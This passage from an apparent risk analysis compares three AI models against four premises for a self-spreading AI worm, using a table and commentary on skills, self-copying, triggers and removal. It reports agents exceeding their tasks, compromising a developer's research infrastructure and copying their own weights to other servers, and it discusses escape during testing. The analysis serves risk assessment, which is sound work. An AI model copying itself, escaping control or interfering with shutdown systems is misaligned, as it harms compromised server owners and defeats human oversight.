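| Premise | Public hosted model (GPT-6 Astra) | Vetted-access model (GPT-6 Cyber) | 27B open-weight model in a purpose-built harness |
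|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Very strong, but the public version refuses most attacks | Very strong, with fewer refusals | Modest, but enough for poorly defended machines |
| Copying | Could install another model; its own weights would have to leak | The same | Can copy its own weights to a server with a suitable graphics processor |
| Something to start it | A criminal who gets past the safeguards, or an agent that exceeds its task | A dishonest user, a stolen account, or an agent that exceeds its task | Anyone who has the harness |
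| Slow removal | Unlikely while it depends on the company's servers | Unlikely for the same reason | Plausible, since no company can switch it off |

Astra would score far higher than the 27B model on any hacking test, and an attacker who controlled it could do great damage to chosen victims. As a worm, it would be limited because its weights are on OpenAI's machines. Astra might install an open-weight model on each victim's server, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's experiment, but those copies would spread no better than the weaker model.

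The main reason to doubt the fourth premise in this case is that OpenAI can switch Astra off, but that ability is less dependable during internal tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, which were running with reduced safeguards, also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Such an agent might interfere with the systems meant to stop it. The most worrying routes to a worm for a public hosted model are therefore an escape during testing and the theft of the weights.

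Vetting limits who can use the model to start an attack but doesn't reduce the model's skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vetting cuts the number of people who might misuse a model to a thousandth, but each of them is ten times as likely to succeed because the model no longer refuses their requests. The overall risk would fall to a hundredth. The benefit would be much smaller if criminals concentrated on stealing vetted users' accounts, which would be more valuable than ordinary ones. OpenAI could close a stolen account once it noticed the theft, and it should find unusual behaviour easier to spot with fewer customers.

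Qwen3.6-27B has the lowest score of the three models but the strongest case for meeting all four premises. In the laboratory, it has broken into servers and copied itself, and the Toronto worm showed how a small model can spread through a network in which few machines could run it. An attacker can train the model not to refuse, nobody can recall the weights, and thousands of attackers could use one well-made harness.

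The evidence is weaker than for Astra's hacking skill, because both experiments used deliberately vulnerable targets and nobody has measured how many suitable servers such a worm would find on the real internet.
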